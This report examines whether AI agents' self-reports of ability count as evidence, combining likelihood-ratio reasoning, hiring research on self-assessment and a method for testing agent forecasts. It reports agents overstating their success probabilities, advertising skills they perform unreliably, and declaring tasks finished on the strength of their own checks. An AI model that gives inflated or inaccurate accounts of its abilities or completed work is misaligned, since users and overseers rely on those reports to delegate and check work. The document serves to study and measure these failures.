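# Should AI agents' self-reported abilities count as evidence of what they can do?

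## What an agent's claim of ability is and when it counts as evidence

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, reading files, running commands or calling other software. A self-report of ability is a statement an agent makes, prompted or unprompted, about what it can do. People now rely on these self-reports when deciding what to delegate. Psychologists who study hiring have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because job applicants also describe their own skills. This report takes much of its vocabulary from their work.

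*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer with a bug in the service that checks users' logins. Before giving the bug to a coding agent, she asks the agent how likely it is to fix it. The agent says 72%, explaining that the issue is well defined, the error message points to the cause, and the fix follows patterns already in the code, but its patch fails.

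The engineer can conclude very little from that failure alone. Even if the agent's 72% estimate was accurate, it should fail on about 28 of every hundred such bugs, and this may have been one of them. She wants to know whether the agent would have given the same number, with similar reasons, for a bug it had no chance of fixing.

### Three kinds of self-report

The 72% is a forecast, meaning a stated probability of success at one particular task. It rests only on the model's reading of the task and whatever the model carries over from training. A standing claim describes a general ability, such as "I can review contracts." It can be true without helping to predict whether the agent will succeed at a specific task, such as fixing the bug at hand. A completion claim is the agent's statement that it has finished a task, and it comes with a product that somebody can inspect.

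Users like the engineer act on all three. Routing software acts mostly on forecasts, which no person needs to read. It uses them to decide whether a small model on the user's own machine should attempt a query or pass it to a larger one in the cloud. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether they could solve a query and used the judgments for this kind of routing.

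Other agents act on standing claims, such as registry listings. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) imagines a planning agent assembling a contract review. It finds a second agent listed in a public registry as able to summarize indemnification clauses (the parts of a contract that settle who covers whose losses) and delegates that piece to it. The second agent returns a fluent but wrong summary, which goes straight into the final document. Evaluators also sometimes question a model and treat its answers as findings about the agent built on it.

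An agent's claim that it has finished a task also affects the agent itself, because it stops working once it has made the claim. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on long computer tasks and found that many of the remaining failures happened at the end, when the agent took its own check as proof of success.

### When a report is evidence

An agent's report that it can do a task is evidence of ability if the agent makes that report more often when it can do the task than when it cannot. The likelihood ratio is the first frequency divided by the second. If the ratio is above 1, the report is evidence that the agent will succeed, and if it is below 1, the report is evidence that the agent will fail. At exactly 1, the report carries no information, however sincere or detailed it looks. Philosophers call the general principle the law of likelihood, and the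 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* derives it from the ordinary rules of probability.

In a hypothetical test, two coding agents each try to fix the same 100 bugs, and each fixes 40. Before each attempt, an engineer asks the agent whether it can fix the bug. Agent A always says yes, while Agent B says yes only for some bugs, and some of its answers are wrong.

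| | "Yes" on the 40 bugs it fixes | "Yes" on the 60 it fails to fix | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | Share fixed after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 60 | 1 | 40% |
| Agent B | 32 | 12 | 4 | 73% |

Agent A's base rate, the share of tasks it succeeds at whatever it reports, is 40%, and the engineer's best estimate after a yes is still 40%. Forty of its answers were correct, but they didn't help her tell which bugs it could fix. Agent B says yes to 80% of the bugs it can fix and 20% of those it can't, a ratio of 4. Multiplying her starting odds of 40 to 60 by 4 gives 160 to 60, so after a yes there is about a 73% chance that Agent B can fix the bug. Its "no" is also useful, since it can fix only 8 of the 56 bugs it says no to.

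The same logic applies when an agent gives a percentage instead of a yes or no. An agent that reports about 72% for every bug it sees is like Agent A answering yes every time, and a plain yes from Agent B is stronger evidence than that percentage.

How often an agent answers yes doesn't by itself determine how strong a yes is as evidence. An agent that answers yes to only 8% of the bugs it can fix, and 2% of those it can't, has the same ratio of 4 as Agent B. The engineer will seldom hear a yes from it, but when she does, it is equally strong evidence. An agent's yes and no can also differ a lot in strength. Suppose a third agent answers yes to all 40 bugs it can fix and to 54 of the 60 it can't. Its yes is very weak evidence (a ratio of 1.1), but all six of its no answers are for bugs it can't fix.

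Standing claims in public registries are much like Agent A's. Mittal points out that the common protocols agents use to find and call each other list a skill as present or absent, with no field for how often the agent does the work correctly. A reliable agent and an unreliable one therefore publish the same listing. The listing still gives some evidence of ability, because an agent listed for contract review is presumably more likely to be able to do it than one listed for photo editing. But it can't help anyone choose among the agents that list contract review.

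The classical school of statistics, that of Fisher and of Neyman and Pearson, rejects the law of likelihood. The philosopher Ian Hacking, after whom the law is often named, came to doubt that a given ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application, a problem that *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) tries to solve. Little of this affects the engineer. If she has counted how often the agent answers yes before successes and before failures, and how often it succeeds, she can move from 40% to 73% by arithmetic that no school disputes. The 72% is a problem for her because she has no such counts for it.

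### Terms from the testing of people

To count successes, someone has to decide what a success is. A self-report or a test is checked against a measured performance, called the criterion. For a coding agent, the criterion might be whether the repaired program passes tests the agent never saw. Criteria can be faulty too. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) reports that concerns about the criteria used to validate the US military's entrance test were a large part of the reason for a project on measuring job performance.

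Grading errors can make an AI model seem to overclaim, or report more ability than it has. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, had people recheck 200 answers that software had graded. The people agreed with 195 of the grades. The other five grades were for correct mathematics answers that the software had marked wrong because of their formatting. A high forecast of success on any of those five would have looked like an overclaim.

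A work sample is a test in which the candidate does a representative piece of the real work and is scored on it. The US government's personnel office gives the example of an applicant for an administrative job who transcribes a memo while assessors count the errors (OPM's *Work Samples and Simulations*). The engineer could give her agent twenty old bugs from the same code, for which she already has the correct fixes. "Structured test" is a broader term for any test that gives every candidate the same questions under the same conditions and scores the answers by the same rules, whether or not the questions resemble the job.

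Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), with negative values when one rises as the other falls. When one set is a predictor, such as test scores or self-ratings, and the other is the criterion, the correlation is called a validity coefficient. According to OPM's *Designing an Assessment Strategy*, a coefficient of .30 is useful for most purposes, and single assessments rarely exceed .50. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports coefficients of .42 for structured interviews, .40 for job knowledge tests and .33 for work samples. The field had quoted .54 for work samples since 1998. So an agent's self-rating doesn't need a coefficient close to 1 to be worth collecting. Even a weak predictor may have incremental validity, meaning that it adds accuracy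 beyond what the tests already give.

A claim of ability needs some consistency to count as evidence. OPM notes that reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements agree, limits validity, because a score that varies at random can't track anything. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small language models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five verbal labels, and a decision to answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer and two points off for a wrong one. Responses in the three formats barely agreed, with correlations of 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. Nearly nine in ten of the numerical answers were 90 or higher. Under the answer-or-pass scoring rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. The largest current models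 may well be more consistent, but anyone relying on a forecast can easily check this.

### Three questions inside the word "validity"

Forecasts are probabilities, and they can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed success rates. A well-calibrated agent fixes about 72 of every 100 bugs it gives a 72% chance of fixing. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the tasks the agent succeeds at from the ones it fails. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, in terms of a bet that a randomly drawn success got a higher forecast than a randomly drawn failure. AUROC is how often that bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

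Forecasts can rank cases correctly without being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives a medical example in which a model estimates two patients' risks at 7% and 1% when the true figures are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly, but its estimates are far too low. Conversely, an agent that succeeds on 40% of bugs and forecasts a 40% chance of success for every bug is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help in choosing between bugs.

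Real measurements show something close to that second case. Ghosh and colleagues tested models on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. After rescaling, stated confidence differed from the observed success rates by less than 4 percentage points on average. Another signal, how much ten sampled answers to the same question agreed with each other, differed by about 7 points. Stated confidence was well calibrated because it stayed near the base rate, but agreement between sampled answers was twice as good at sorting right answers from wrong ones.

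All this makes "are self-reports valid?" a treacherous question, because it could mean any of three things:

- Do self-ratings put different people, or different agents, in the right order?
- Do one agent's forecasts put its own tasks in the right order?
- Is the stated level right, so that 72% means 72%?

A company choosing which agent to buy cares about the order of agents. A team deciding which bugs to give an agent it already has cares about the order of tasks. The engineer with one agent and one bug needs the level, because she has to weigh the chance of a fix against the harm a bad patch could do.

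A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. Suppose one agent fixes 30 bugs in 100 and forecasts a 30% chance of success on every bug, while another fixes 60 and forecasts 60% on every bug. These forecasts rank the two agents correctly and match their success rates, but they don't help anyone choose which bugs to give either agent, because each agent's forecast is the same for every bug. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found roughly the reverse, in that every model they tested was overconfident, but most did better than chance at ranking tasks by their likelihood of success.

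Validity coefficients in hiring research compare people with each other, so they can inform how we rank agents but reveal little about whether a single agent can tell which tasks it can do. A closer human parallel for that ability is research on metacognition, the ability to recognize when one's own thinking has succeeded, which compares a person's confidence with their accuracy on each trial. But Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that simple correlations pick up response biases, such as a habit of giving high ratings to everything.

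### Which agent the report is about

Unlike a human applicant's claim of ability, a software agent's claim leaves doubt about whose ability is in question. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is everything other than the model: the prompts, the tools, the settings, and the code that decides what happens after each step. The model and harness together produce a self-report, and the report is about the two combined, even when people remember only the model's name.

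The harness can matter as much as the choice of model. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in a harness called OpenHands and 19 in another called PI. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI, so which model was better depended on the harness. A standing claim that Claude is the better of the two at command-line work is therefore too indefinite to be true or false unless it specifies the harness. For much the same reason, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) objects to evaluators who question a model with no tools or memory and a short list of possible actions, then draw conclusions about the agent.

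The engineer's 72% is a self-report only in the sense that the agent that made the forecast and the agent that would fix the bug used the same model. In the setup of Kaddour and colleagues, the forecasting agent had a different prompt and was not allowed to run code.

Self-reports can also become outdated. Mittal warns that a provider can replace the model behind a listing without changing the listing, and any likelihood ratio the engineer had worked out would then apply only to the old agent. A new prompt or a missing tool could have the same effect. Yang and colleagues point out that training a model to assess its ability can also change that ability, so they compared each trained model's reports with what it could do after the training.

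## How well people's self-assessments predict their performance

Psychologists have compared people's ratings of their own abilities with their measured performance in thousands of studies of students, nurses, machinists, athletes, managers and others. The correlation is usually between .2 and .4, which means that people who rate themselves highly tend to perform better, with many exceptions. Like the rest of hiring research, nearly all of these studies compare people with one another, so they are mainly evidence about whether self-reports can rank agents.

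### How strong the relationship is

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014), the broadest summary, averaged the results of 22 meta-analyses and found a mean correlation of .29 between self-evaluation and performance. The lowest correlation was .09, for nonverbal skills such as telling from people's eyes whether they are lying. The highest was .63, for competence in a language, and the rest were no higher than .39.

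If self-ratings and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of .29 means that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating will perform better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 53% for a correlation of .09 and 72% for .63.

The average of .29 is rough because Zell and Krizan gave each meta-analysis the same weight, although the smallest covered 1,122 people and the largest 125,308, and because some of the meta-analyses drew on the same studies. One of the oldest, by Mabe and West (1982), also has a mean of .29, from 267 correlations in 55 studies. But those correlations varied so much (a standard deviation of .25) that about one in eight would be below zero if they followed a bell curve. George (1988), in *An Evaluation of Self-Assessment for Personnel Selection in New Zealand*, cites a weighted average of .19 from Mabe and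 West's review. If the weights were sample sizes, as is usual, the larger studies must have found weaker relationships.

People judge their own intelligence only slightly more accurately than they judge their abilities on average, even though they have had years of school grades to learn from. In *How Smart Do You Think You Are?*, Freund and Kasten (2011) pooled 154 correlations between self-estimates and ability test scores from 41 studies and found an average correlation of .33.

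At work, the usual check on a self-rating is the supervisor's rating of the same person. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (Heidemeier and Moser, 2009) reports a correlation of .22 between the two, across 115 samples and 37,752 people. The ratings are noisy, since two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and a statistical correction for this noise raises the correlation to .34. The uncorrected .22 is the relevant figure for anyone who has to act on real ratings, because those ratings include the noise.

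Self-ratings can correlate with ability and still mainly measure something else. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010) examined students' and trainees' ratings of their own knowledge. The ratings correlated moderately with what the learners had learned, and more strongly with their motivation and their satisfaction with the course. This held even when learners had practiced rating themselves and received feedback on their ratings. Yet nearly a third of the studies that used such ratings to evaluate a course treated them as evidence of learning. Armstrong and Fukami, in a commentary on the paper, put the data at 166 studies and 41,237 learners, three quarters of them at university. They worry that an entertaining course could earn high self-assessments without teaching people much.

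### When people judge themselves more accurately

The best-supported advice is to ask about something specific. Among the meta-analyses that Zell and Krizan combined, seven compared specific self-evaluations with broad ones. The specific ones correlated .28 with performance and the broad ones .18. People rating their athletic ability can choose which sports count, and will probably choose the ones they are good at, but they have less choice when rating how well they shoot free throws. An AI agent's standing claim such as "I can review contracts" is similarly broad, because it doesn't specify which contracts or what counts as a review. This is a reason to expect agents' forecasts about particular tasks to be more accurate than their standing claims, though the human data can't confirm it for AI agents.

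People judge their performance almost no better after doing a task than before. In four meta-analyses that compared the two, self-assessments correlated with performance at .29 after the task and .27 before. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's existing opinion of themselves affects how hard a task feels, so that someone with a low opinion finds it harder than an equally successful person with a high one. Having done the work is therefore little reason to trust a person's account of how it went. This applies only loosely to an agent's claim that it has finished a task, because the agent may have better evidence than memory, such as the output of a test it ran.

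Zell and Krizan also report that self-evaluations are more accurate for familiar tasks (.32, against .26 for unfamiliar ones) and for simple tasks (.32, against .21 for tasks of medium complexity and .20 for highly complex ones). Both results sound plausible, but each rests on just two meta-analyses, and the two on complexity conflict. For simple tasks, one found a correlation of .53 and the other .10. Neither found a correlation below .14 for harder tasks, so the one that found .10 must have found self-evaluations *more* accurate for harder tasks than for simple ones. The average still falls with complexity because the drop in the other meta-analysis was so large.

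The advantage of objective criteria, such as the number of test items a person answers correctly, is just as fragile, because it depends on one meta-analysis. Zell and Krizan found an average correlation of .30 in four meta-analyses that used only objective measures and .22 in four that used only subjective ones, such as a teacher's or supervisor's opinion. Without the language meta-analysis, at .63, the other three objective ones average about .19, which is below the subjective figure. There is still a good statistical reason to prefer objective criteria, because noise in a criterion lowers every correlation with it. In the ten meta-analyses that gave figures both with and without a correction for measurement error, the average was .35 with the correction and .27 without. So a low correlation may reflect error in the supervisor's rating as much as error in the worker's. Zell and Krizan call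 their approach descriptive and did not test whether any of these differences could be due to chance.

Zell and Krizan favor feedback as the explanation for why people assess their language skills more accurately than their nonverbal skills. Language learners constantly find out whether others have understood them, but people who think someone is lying rarely learn whether they were right. Zell and Krizan did not test feedback as a separate factor, but other work also suggests that it matters. According to Armstrong and Fukami, Sitzmann and colleagues found the strongest link between self-assessment and learning among people who had practiced assessing themselves and had heard from someone else how accurate they were. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which covers 67 studies and more than 68,500 people, found that training and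 the criteria people received for judging themselves both mattered. Its overall correlation was .47, well below Zell and Krizan's .63 for languages but higher than the averages for other skills.

In two of the syntheses, self-assessments predicted performance better when people compared themselves with others. Freund and Kasten found higher correlations for scales that named a comparison group, and Mabe and West found the same for relative ratings in general. One likely reason is that people agree more on what "better at arithmetic than most of my class" means than on what "good at arithmetic" means.

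Mabe and West's best-known result is that how well self-ratings predict performance depends on the conditions under which people make them. Four conditions on their original list made a clear difference: raters compared themselves with others, expected someone to check the rating, were anonymous, and had some experience of self-evaluation. By George's account, the average correlation between self-ratings and performance was .00 in studies with none of the measured conditions and .64 in studies with any four of them. The explanation for the effect of checking is that people want both to see themselves accurately and to look good to others, and expecting a check strengthens the first motive.

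Employers can't count on reaching .64 by recreating the favorable conditions, because the figure comes from comparing studies that also differed in many other ways. Ratings also can't be anonymous when they help decide whom to hire. *Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device* reports an attempt to recreate the favorable conditions, with mixed results. Workers no longer rated themselves too generously, and their ratings agreed with their supervisors'. But the study attributes part of that agreement to the halo effect, the habit of letting one overall impression decide the rating of every separate quality. When George tried self-assessment in real organizations in New Zealand, no moderating factor worked consistently across settings.

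Of these conditions, the expectation of being checked is the easiest to try with agents. The engineer can tell her coding agent that hidden tests will determine whether its forecast was right. This may not help, since the effect in people supposedly comes from a concern for reputation, but comparing the accuracy of forecasts made with and without the warning would show whether it does.

### Ranking people correctly while rating too high

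Self-ratings can rank people correctly and still be too high. Zell and Krizan point out that the correlations in all 22 of their meta-analyses are compatible with people generally overrating themselves, generally underrating themselves, or a mixture of the two.

In two older studies of managers, both in a table that George compiled, self-ratings were about equally good at ranking people but differed in how generous they were. In a 1968 study by Thornton, 64 senior managers' ratings of their own work correlated .22 with their superiors' ratings, and the managers rated themselves much higher than their superiors did. In a 1974 study by Heneman of 102 managers, the correlation for overall effectiveness was .26, but these managers rated themselves lower than their superiors did.

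The first pattern is more common. In Heidemeier and Moser's Western samples, which include 35,417 people, self-ratings averaged about a third of a standard deviation above supervisors' ratings (d = 0.32). If both sets of ratings follow bell curves, the average worker's self-rating is higher than about 63% of supervisors' ratings. This inflation is moderate, but most of the people in the samples already had the job, and applicants have more to gain from exaggerating.

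If we know that a group of workers overrates itself by ten points on average, we can correct the group's average by subtracting ten points from each rating. This doesn't correct a poor ranking, because subtracting the same number from everyone leaves the order unchanged.

#### Do the least able overrate themselves the most?

In a widely cited 1999 paper, Kruger and Dunning tested people on humor, logical reasoning and English grammar, and reported that the worst performers were also the most likely to overestimate how well they had done. According to Freund and Kasten's summary of the results, the bottom quarter overestimated themselves most, while the best performers underestimated themselves slightly. Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people who lack a skill also have trouble recognizing their mistakes. For example, someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences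 and won't notice that they are bad.

Critics such as Krueger and Mueller replied that much of the pattern could be regression to the mean. Whenever two measures correlate imperfectly, people at the extreme of one will on average be less extreme on the other. The people with the lowest test scores will therefore tend to estimate their performance as closer to the middle, and so too high, regardless of what they know about themselves.

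The pattern Kruger and Dunning found can appear even if everyone has the same weak insight into their own ability and the same tendency to rate themselves a little generously. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people place themselves at the 65th percentile on average, and that every 10 percentile points of real ability raise their self-placement by 3. The bottom quarter of performers, who are on average at about the 12th percentile, will place themselves at about the 54th. The top quarter, who are at about the 88th, will place themselves at about the 76th. So the bottom quarter overestimate themselves by around 41 points, and the top quarter underestimate themselves by around 11.

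Kruger and Dunning replied in 2002 that the asymmetry between low and high performers doesn't completely disappear after correcting for the unreliability of the tests. Nine years later, Freund and Kasten still described the matter as open. The correction addresses one source of regression, the bad luck that puts some people in the bottom quarter on the day. But the invented example contains no bad luck and still produces the asymmetry, because a general tendency to rate oneself generously shifts everyone's self-placement upward. The asymmetry that remains after the correction is therefore weak evidence that incompetence itself makes people worse at judging their own performance. Evidence that poor performers are worse than good ones at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones would support that idea better.

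The pattern matters to someone deciding whom to believe, whichever explanation is right. If three coding agents all forecast a 70% chance of fixing each bug but actually fix 20%, 50% and 80% of them, the weakest overclaims by 50 percentage points and the strongest underclaims by 10. A buyer who saw only those gaps might conclude that the weakest agent was uniquely bad at predicting its own performance, even though all three gave the same forecast.

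### How work samples, interviews and tests compare

Employers have other ways to predict performance, and for many years the standard reference on how well each one works was a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, re-examined the meta-analyses behind such summaries and lowered most of the top validity estimates by .10 to .20. The table gives the old and new values for five leading predictors of overall job performance, as Sackett and colleagues compared them a year later. The last column gives the validity an employer can expect to exceed in nine settings out of ten.

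| Predictor | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Biodata, scored by past results | .35 | .38 | .26 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by set rules. Biodata, short for biographical data, comes from a questionnaire about the applicant's past. The employer scores each answer by how well it predicted performance among earlier workers. Biodata is also a kind of self-report, and it is among the best predictors in the table. Unlike in a self-assessment, applicants report facts about themselves and the employer infers their ability from those facts.

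The last column shows that the averages may not hold in a particular setting. Structured interviews have the highest mean, but their validity varies so much between settings that a cautious employer might prefer biodata. Sackett and colleagues suggest several reasons for the variation, including that some organizations design their interviews and exercises more carefully than others.

#### Range restriction

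Some of the revisions come from newer data, and others from a dispute about a statistical adjustment for what psychologists call range restriction. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores the most, because nearly all of them are tall, but it would be a much better guide among everyone who ever wanted to turn professional. Similarly, if a firm hires only people with high test scores, the correlation between scores and performance will be lower among those workers than it would have been among all the applicants. Researchers try to estimate the higher figure because the firm wants to choose from all the applicants.

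In the simplest case, where the firm hired people on the test itself, the corrected correlation is

r_c = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the workers and U is the spread (standard deviation) of the applicants' scores divided by the spread of the workers' scores. Say the correlation among workers is .30. If the workers' spread is 70% of the applicants', U is about 1.43 and the corrected value is .41. If the workers' spread is 95% of the applicants', the corrected value is only .31. So a great deal depends on how much hiring narrowed the range, and most studies contain no record of it.

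The reason is that researchers usually test people who already work for the firm. Sackett and colleagues estimate that these concurrent studies make up about 80% of the total. The firm hired those workers by some other method, perhaps an interview and a check of their qualifications, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have scored on the test. Researchers can compare the spread of scores among applicants with the spread among those hired only in predictive studies, where they test applicants and wait to see how the successful ones perform. Earlier meta-analysts took the average narrowing from predictive studies and applied it to all studies. Sackett and colleagues argue that the narrowing in most concurrent studies is slight. They calculate that it is substantial only if the original hiring method correlated above .70 with the new test and the firm hired no more than about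 one applicant in ten. The older corrections therefore treated many cases like the .31 above as if they were the .41. SIOP, the professional society for the field, advises researchers not to correct when in doubt.

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, argue that a blanket rule against correcting goes too far, because hiring can narrow the range of scores even when there is no record of it. They cite evidence that workers' scores typically have only about 70% of the applicants' spread on cognitive tests and around 90% on personality measures, so such a rule will hurt cognitive tests more. They also point to older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies produced similar correlations, which would be odd if hiring had narrowed the range much more in one kind of study. They propose estimating the applicants' spread from national test norms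 and reducing it somewhat, since the applicants for any one job vary less than the workforce does.

Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, adds that employers select for intelligence even without giving a test. They ask for degrees and hold interviews, both of which favor quick thinkers, and people tend to move into jobs that suit their abilities. Kulikowski also thinks the old and new figures for cognitive tests are not comparable, because the old one (.51) was for jobs of medium complexity, while the new one (.31) mixes jobs of all kinds.

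Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies, but they find it implausible that hiring in the average study was as strict as the critics' case requires. Newer evidence on cognitive tests also supports them. A meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century put the validity of these tests at .23, even after correcting for range restriction, so the disputed correction can't fully explain the fall from .51. The researchers behind it suggest that jobs have changed, with less manufacturing and more teamwork, so that intelligence accounts for a smaller part of job performance.

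The dispute matters less for judging self-assessment than it might seem, because if the critics are right, tests predict performance better than the revised figures suggest, and self-ratings look worse by comparison. How well a predictor works also depends on the group of agents a buyer is choosing from. Someone choosing among the top five agents on a public benchmark is looking at a narrow range of ability, much like a researcher who tests current employees, and should expect any predictor to separate them poorly.

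Self-ratings can also have a narrow range because nearly everybody rates themselves highly. Correcting for this would be wrong, since anyone who uses the ratings will get the same narrow range.

### Why .29 is not nearly as good as .33

Zell and Krizan's average for self-evaluations is .29, close to the revised figure of .33 for work samples. That similarity could mislead readers into thinking that asking people how good they are works almost as well as watching them do the job. Because asking is also much cheaper, an engineer might make the same mistake with her agent and skip testing it on the twenty old bugs.

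The .33 for work samples is corrected for noise in the performance ratings, whereas 21 of the 22 figures behind the .29 for self-assessment are uncorrected. Sackett and colleagues generally assumed a reliability of .60 for those ratings. If that was the only correction to the work-sample figure, the raw correlation was about .26, which makes self-assessment's .29 look even better.

The .33 and the .29 are hard to compare because they rest on different measures of performance. The .33 is a correlation with overall job performance, usually a supervisor's judgment of months of work, which may reflect how helpful or dependable a person is as well as how skilled. Much of the evidence behind the .29 concerns narrower abilities. Seven of the 22 meta-analyses are about academic ability, where students might rate their mathematics and then take a mathematics test. Others compare self-rated memory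 with memory tests, or sporting confidence with sporting results. These outcomes are easier to predict than overall job performance. The six meta-analyses about vocational skills average .26, and even there, part of the evidence comes from workers and supervisors rating the same past performance, which does not show how well self-assessments predict future work.

Most people in the self-assessment studies were students, athletes or current employees, not job applicants. Often nothing depended on their self-ratings, whereas an applicant could be turned down because of theirs.

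A fair test would compare how well self-assessments and work samples predict the same later performance in the same group of applicants. Little evidence comes close to that. In their 1982 review of alternatives to testing, Reilly and Chao found an average correlation of .15 for self-assessment, but George notes that it was based on only three correlations. They found an average of .35 for biodata, according to Rothstein and colleagues (1990). In a 1984 review, Hunter and Hunter found .00 for self-assessment, based on four correlations, and .47 for cognitive tests. Both reviews found far lower correlations for self-assessment than for the alternatives, but three or four correlations are too few for a precise estimate, and the .47 dates from before the revision.

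George gathered a larger set of 53 correlations from work and work-related settings. They ranged from −.07 to .81, with a weighted average of .18. Machinists' ratings of their own competence, for example, correlated about .5 with their foremen's assessments and their output, while nurses' self-ratings correlated .05 with their supervisors'. One very large sample, of 8,493 managers whose self-ratings were almost unrelated to how fast they had advanced, lowered the average. Correcting the .18 for noisy ratings, in the same way as the work-sample figure, raises it to about .23, compared with .33 for work samples. The bet on two random people would then succeed 57% of the time with self-ratings and 61% with work samples. The difference is modest, but George's set includes many studies in which no one was applying for anything, and some that used test scores as the criterion, so it probably overstates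 how well self-assessment would work in hiring.

George's own trials were closer to real hiring. He asked 69 organizations to include self-assessment in their selection procedures. Fourteen did, and four of those produced enough data to analyze: an electronics manufacturer, a food processor, a nursing course and a government department. The self-assessments had poor validity. George blamed the situation more than the people, and thought applicants would keep describing themselves inaccurately as long as employers kept them out of the decision.

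In *Construct Validity of Self- and Peer Evaluations of Performance Dimensions*, Shore, Shore and Thornton (1992) studied candidates for management who rated themselves and one another at an assessment center, where trained assessors observe candidates working through simulated tasks. Both self- and peer ratings were related to the assessors' ratings of management potential, but only the peer ratings predicted who advanced in their jobs.

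## How to measure whether an agent's self-report is valid

The engineer with the coding agent can run a fair test that researchers who study hiring rarely can. She can ask the agent to forecast whether it will fix each of a hundred bugs, have it attempt them all, then wipe its memory and have it attempt them again. The steps below use her case as an example, but they apply to any agent whose work somebody can score.

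### Define the job and draw the tasks

The evaluator starts by writing down what the agent will do, with which model, tools and budget, and what counts as success. "Fixes bugs" is too vague. "Fixes a reported bug in our login service, in one attempt, with at most 70 commands, so that the hidden tests pass" describes something an agent can clearly succeed or fail at.

The accuracy of an agent's forecast depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 bugs from public software projects. One agent fixed 34% of the bugs on a single try, but would fix 53% at least once in five tries. A forecast of 50% from that agent would be much too high for one try and about right for five.

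The tasks should then resemble the job. The simplest source is the team's own records, from which she picks a hundred bugs at random from all those closed in recent months. Choosing by hand tends to skew the sample, because people remember dramatic bugs better than dull ones.

A random sample can still be too uniform. If the agent fixes 97 of the hundred bugs, the three failures are too few to show whether its forecasts separate failures from successes. A sample of nearly impossible bugs has the same problem. Hiring researchers call this range restriction, and Salgado (2018) notes in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d* that it can make a predictor's AUROC look lower than it is. If the real job consists mostly of easy bugs, the remedy is a larger sample of the same work, because harder bugs would test the agent for a different job.

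Mixing very easy tasks with very hard ones can cause the opposite error. For one experiment, Barkan and colleagues needed tasks with an even chance of success, so they took 271 programming problems that every tested model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, leaving out the 676 in between. This suited their purpose of testing whether models learn from failure. But those two groups are probably easier to tell apart than ordinary tasks, so an AUROC from such a set may overstate how well the agent predicts its own success.

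If an old bug comes from public code, the model may also have seen the fix in training, in which case its success shows recall more than skill. The engineer can avoid this by using bugs from private code or bugs that the team fixed after the model's training data ends. The engineer should also remove the project's later history, or the agent may look up the answer there. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends tests that generate fresh variants of a task, for example by renaming data fields or changing the order in which a tool returns its results.

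### Record the forecast before any attempt

The agent should give its forecast in a separate session, and the agent that attempts the task should never see it. Otherwise the forecast might affect the attempt. For example, an agent that has just said 30% might give up early. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) describes a read-only probe whose answers don't affect what the working agent does or when it stops.

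The wording of the prompt also affects whether a self-report is valid. Barkan and colleagues told each model not to solve the problem, but to estimate its chance of solving it in a single attempt and to reply with only a percentage. They warned the model that a later failure would be very costly, but didn't tell it to avoid overconfidence. That seems a sensible compromise, because a model that lowers its estimates after a prompt hints that they are too high may show only that it can follow the hint.

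A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, can spoil this step by solving the task while considering the question. Its forecast is then a report on finished work. Barkan and colleagues prevented this on short problems by setting the reasoning budget to zero. Their result therefore describes the models with reasoning switched off, which isn't how most people would use them for difficult work.

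Longer tasks are a better solution because an agent can seldom solve them just by thinking. Kaddour and colleagues used bugs whose fixes averaged 107 lines across four files, and let the forecasting agent read and search the code but not change or run it. The engineer can do the same, but she should still read some of the forecasting transcripts, since a strong model may write out the whole fix anyway.

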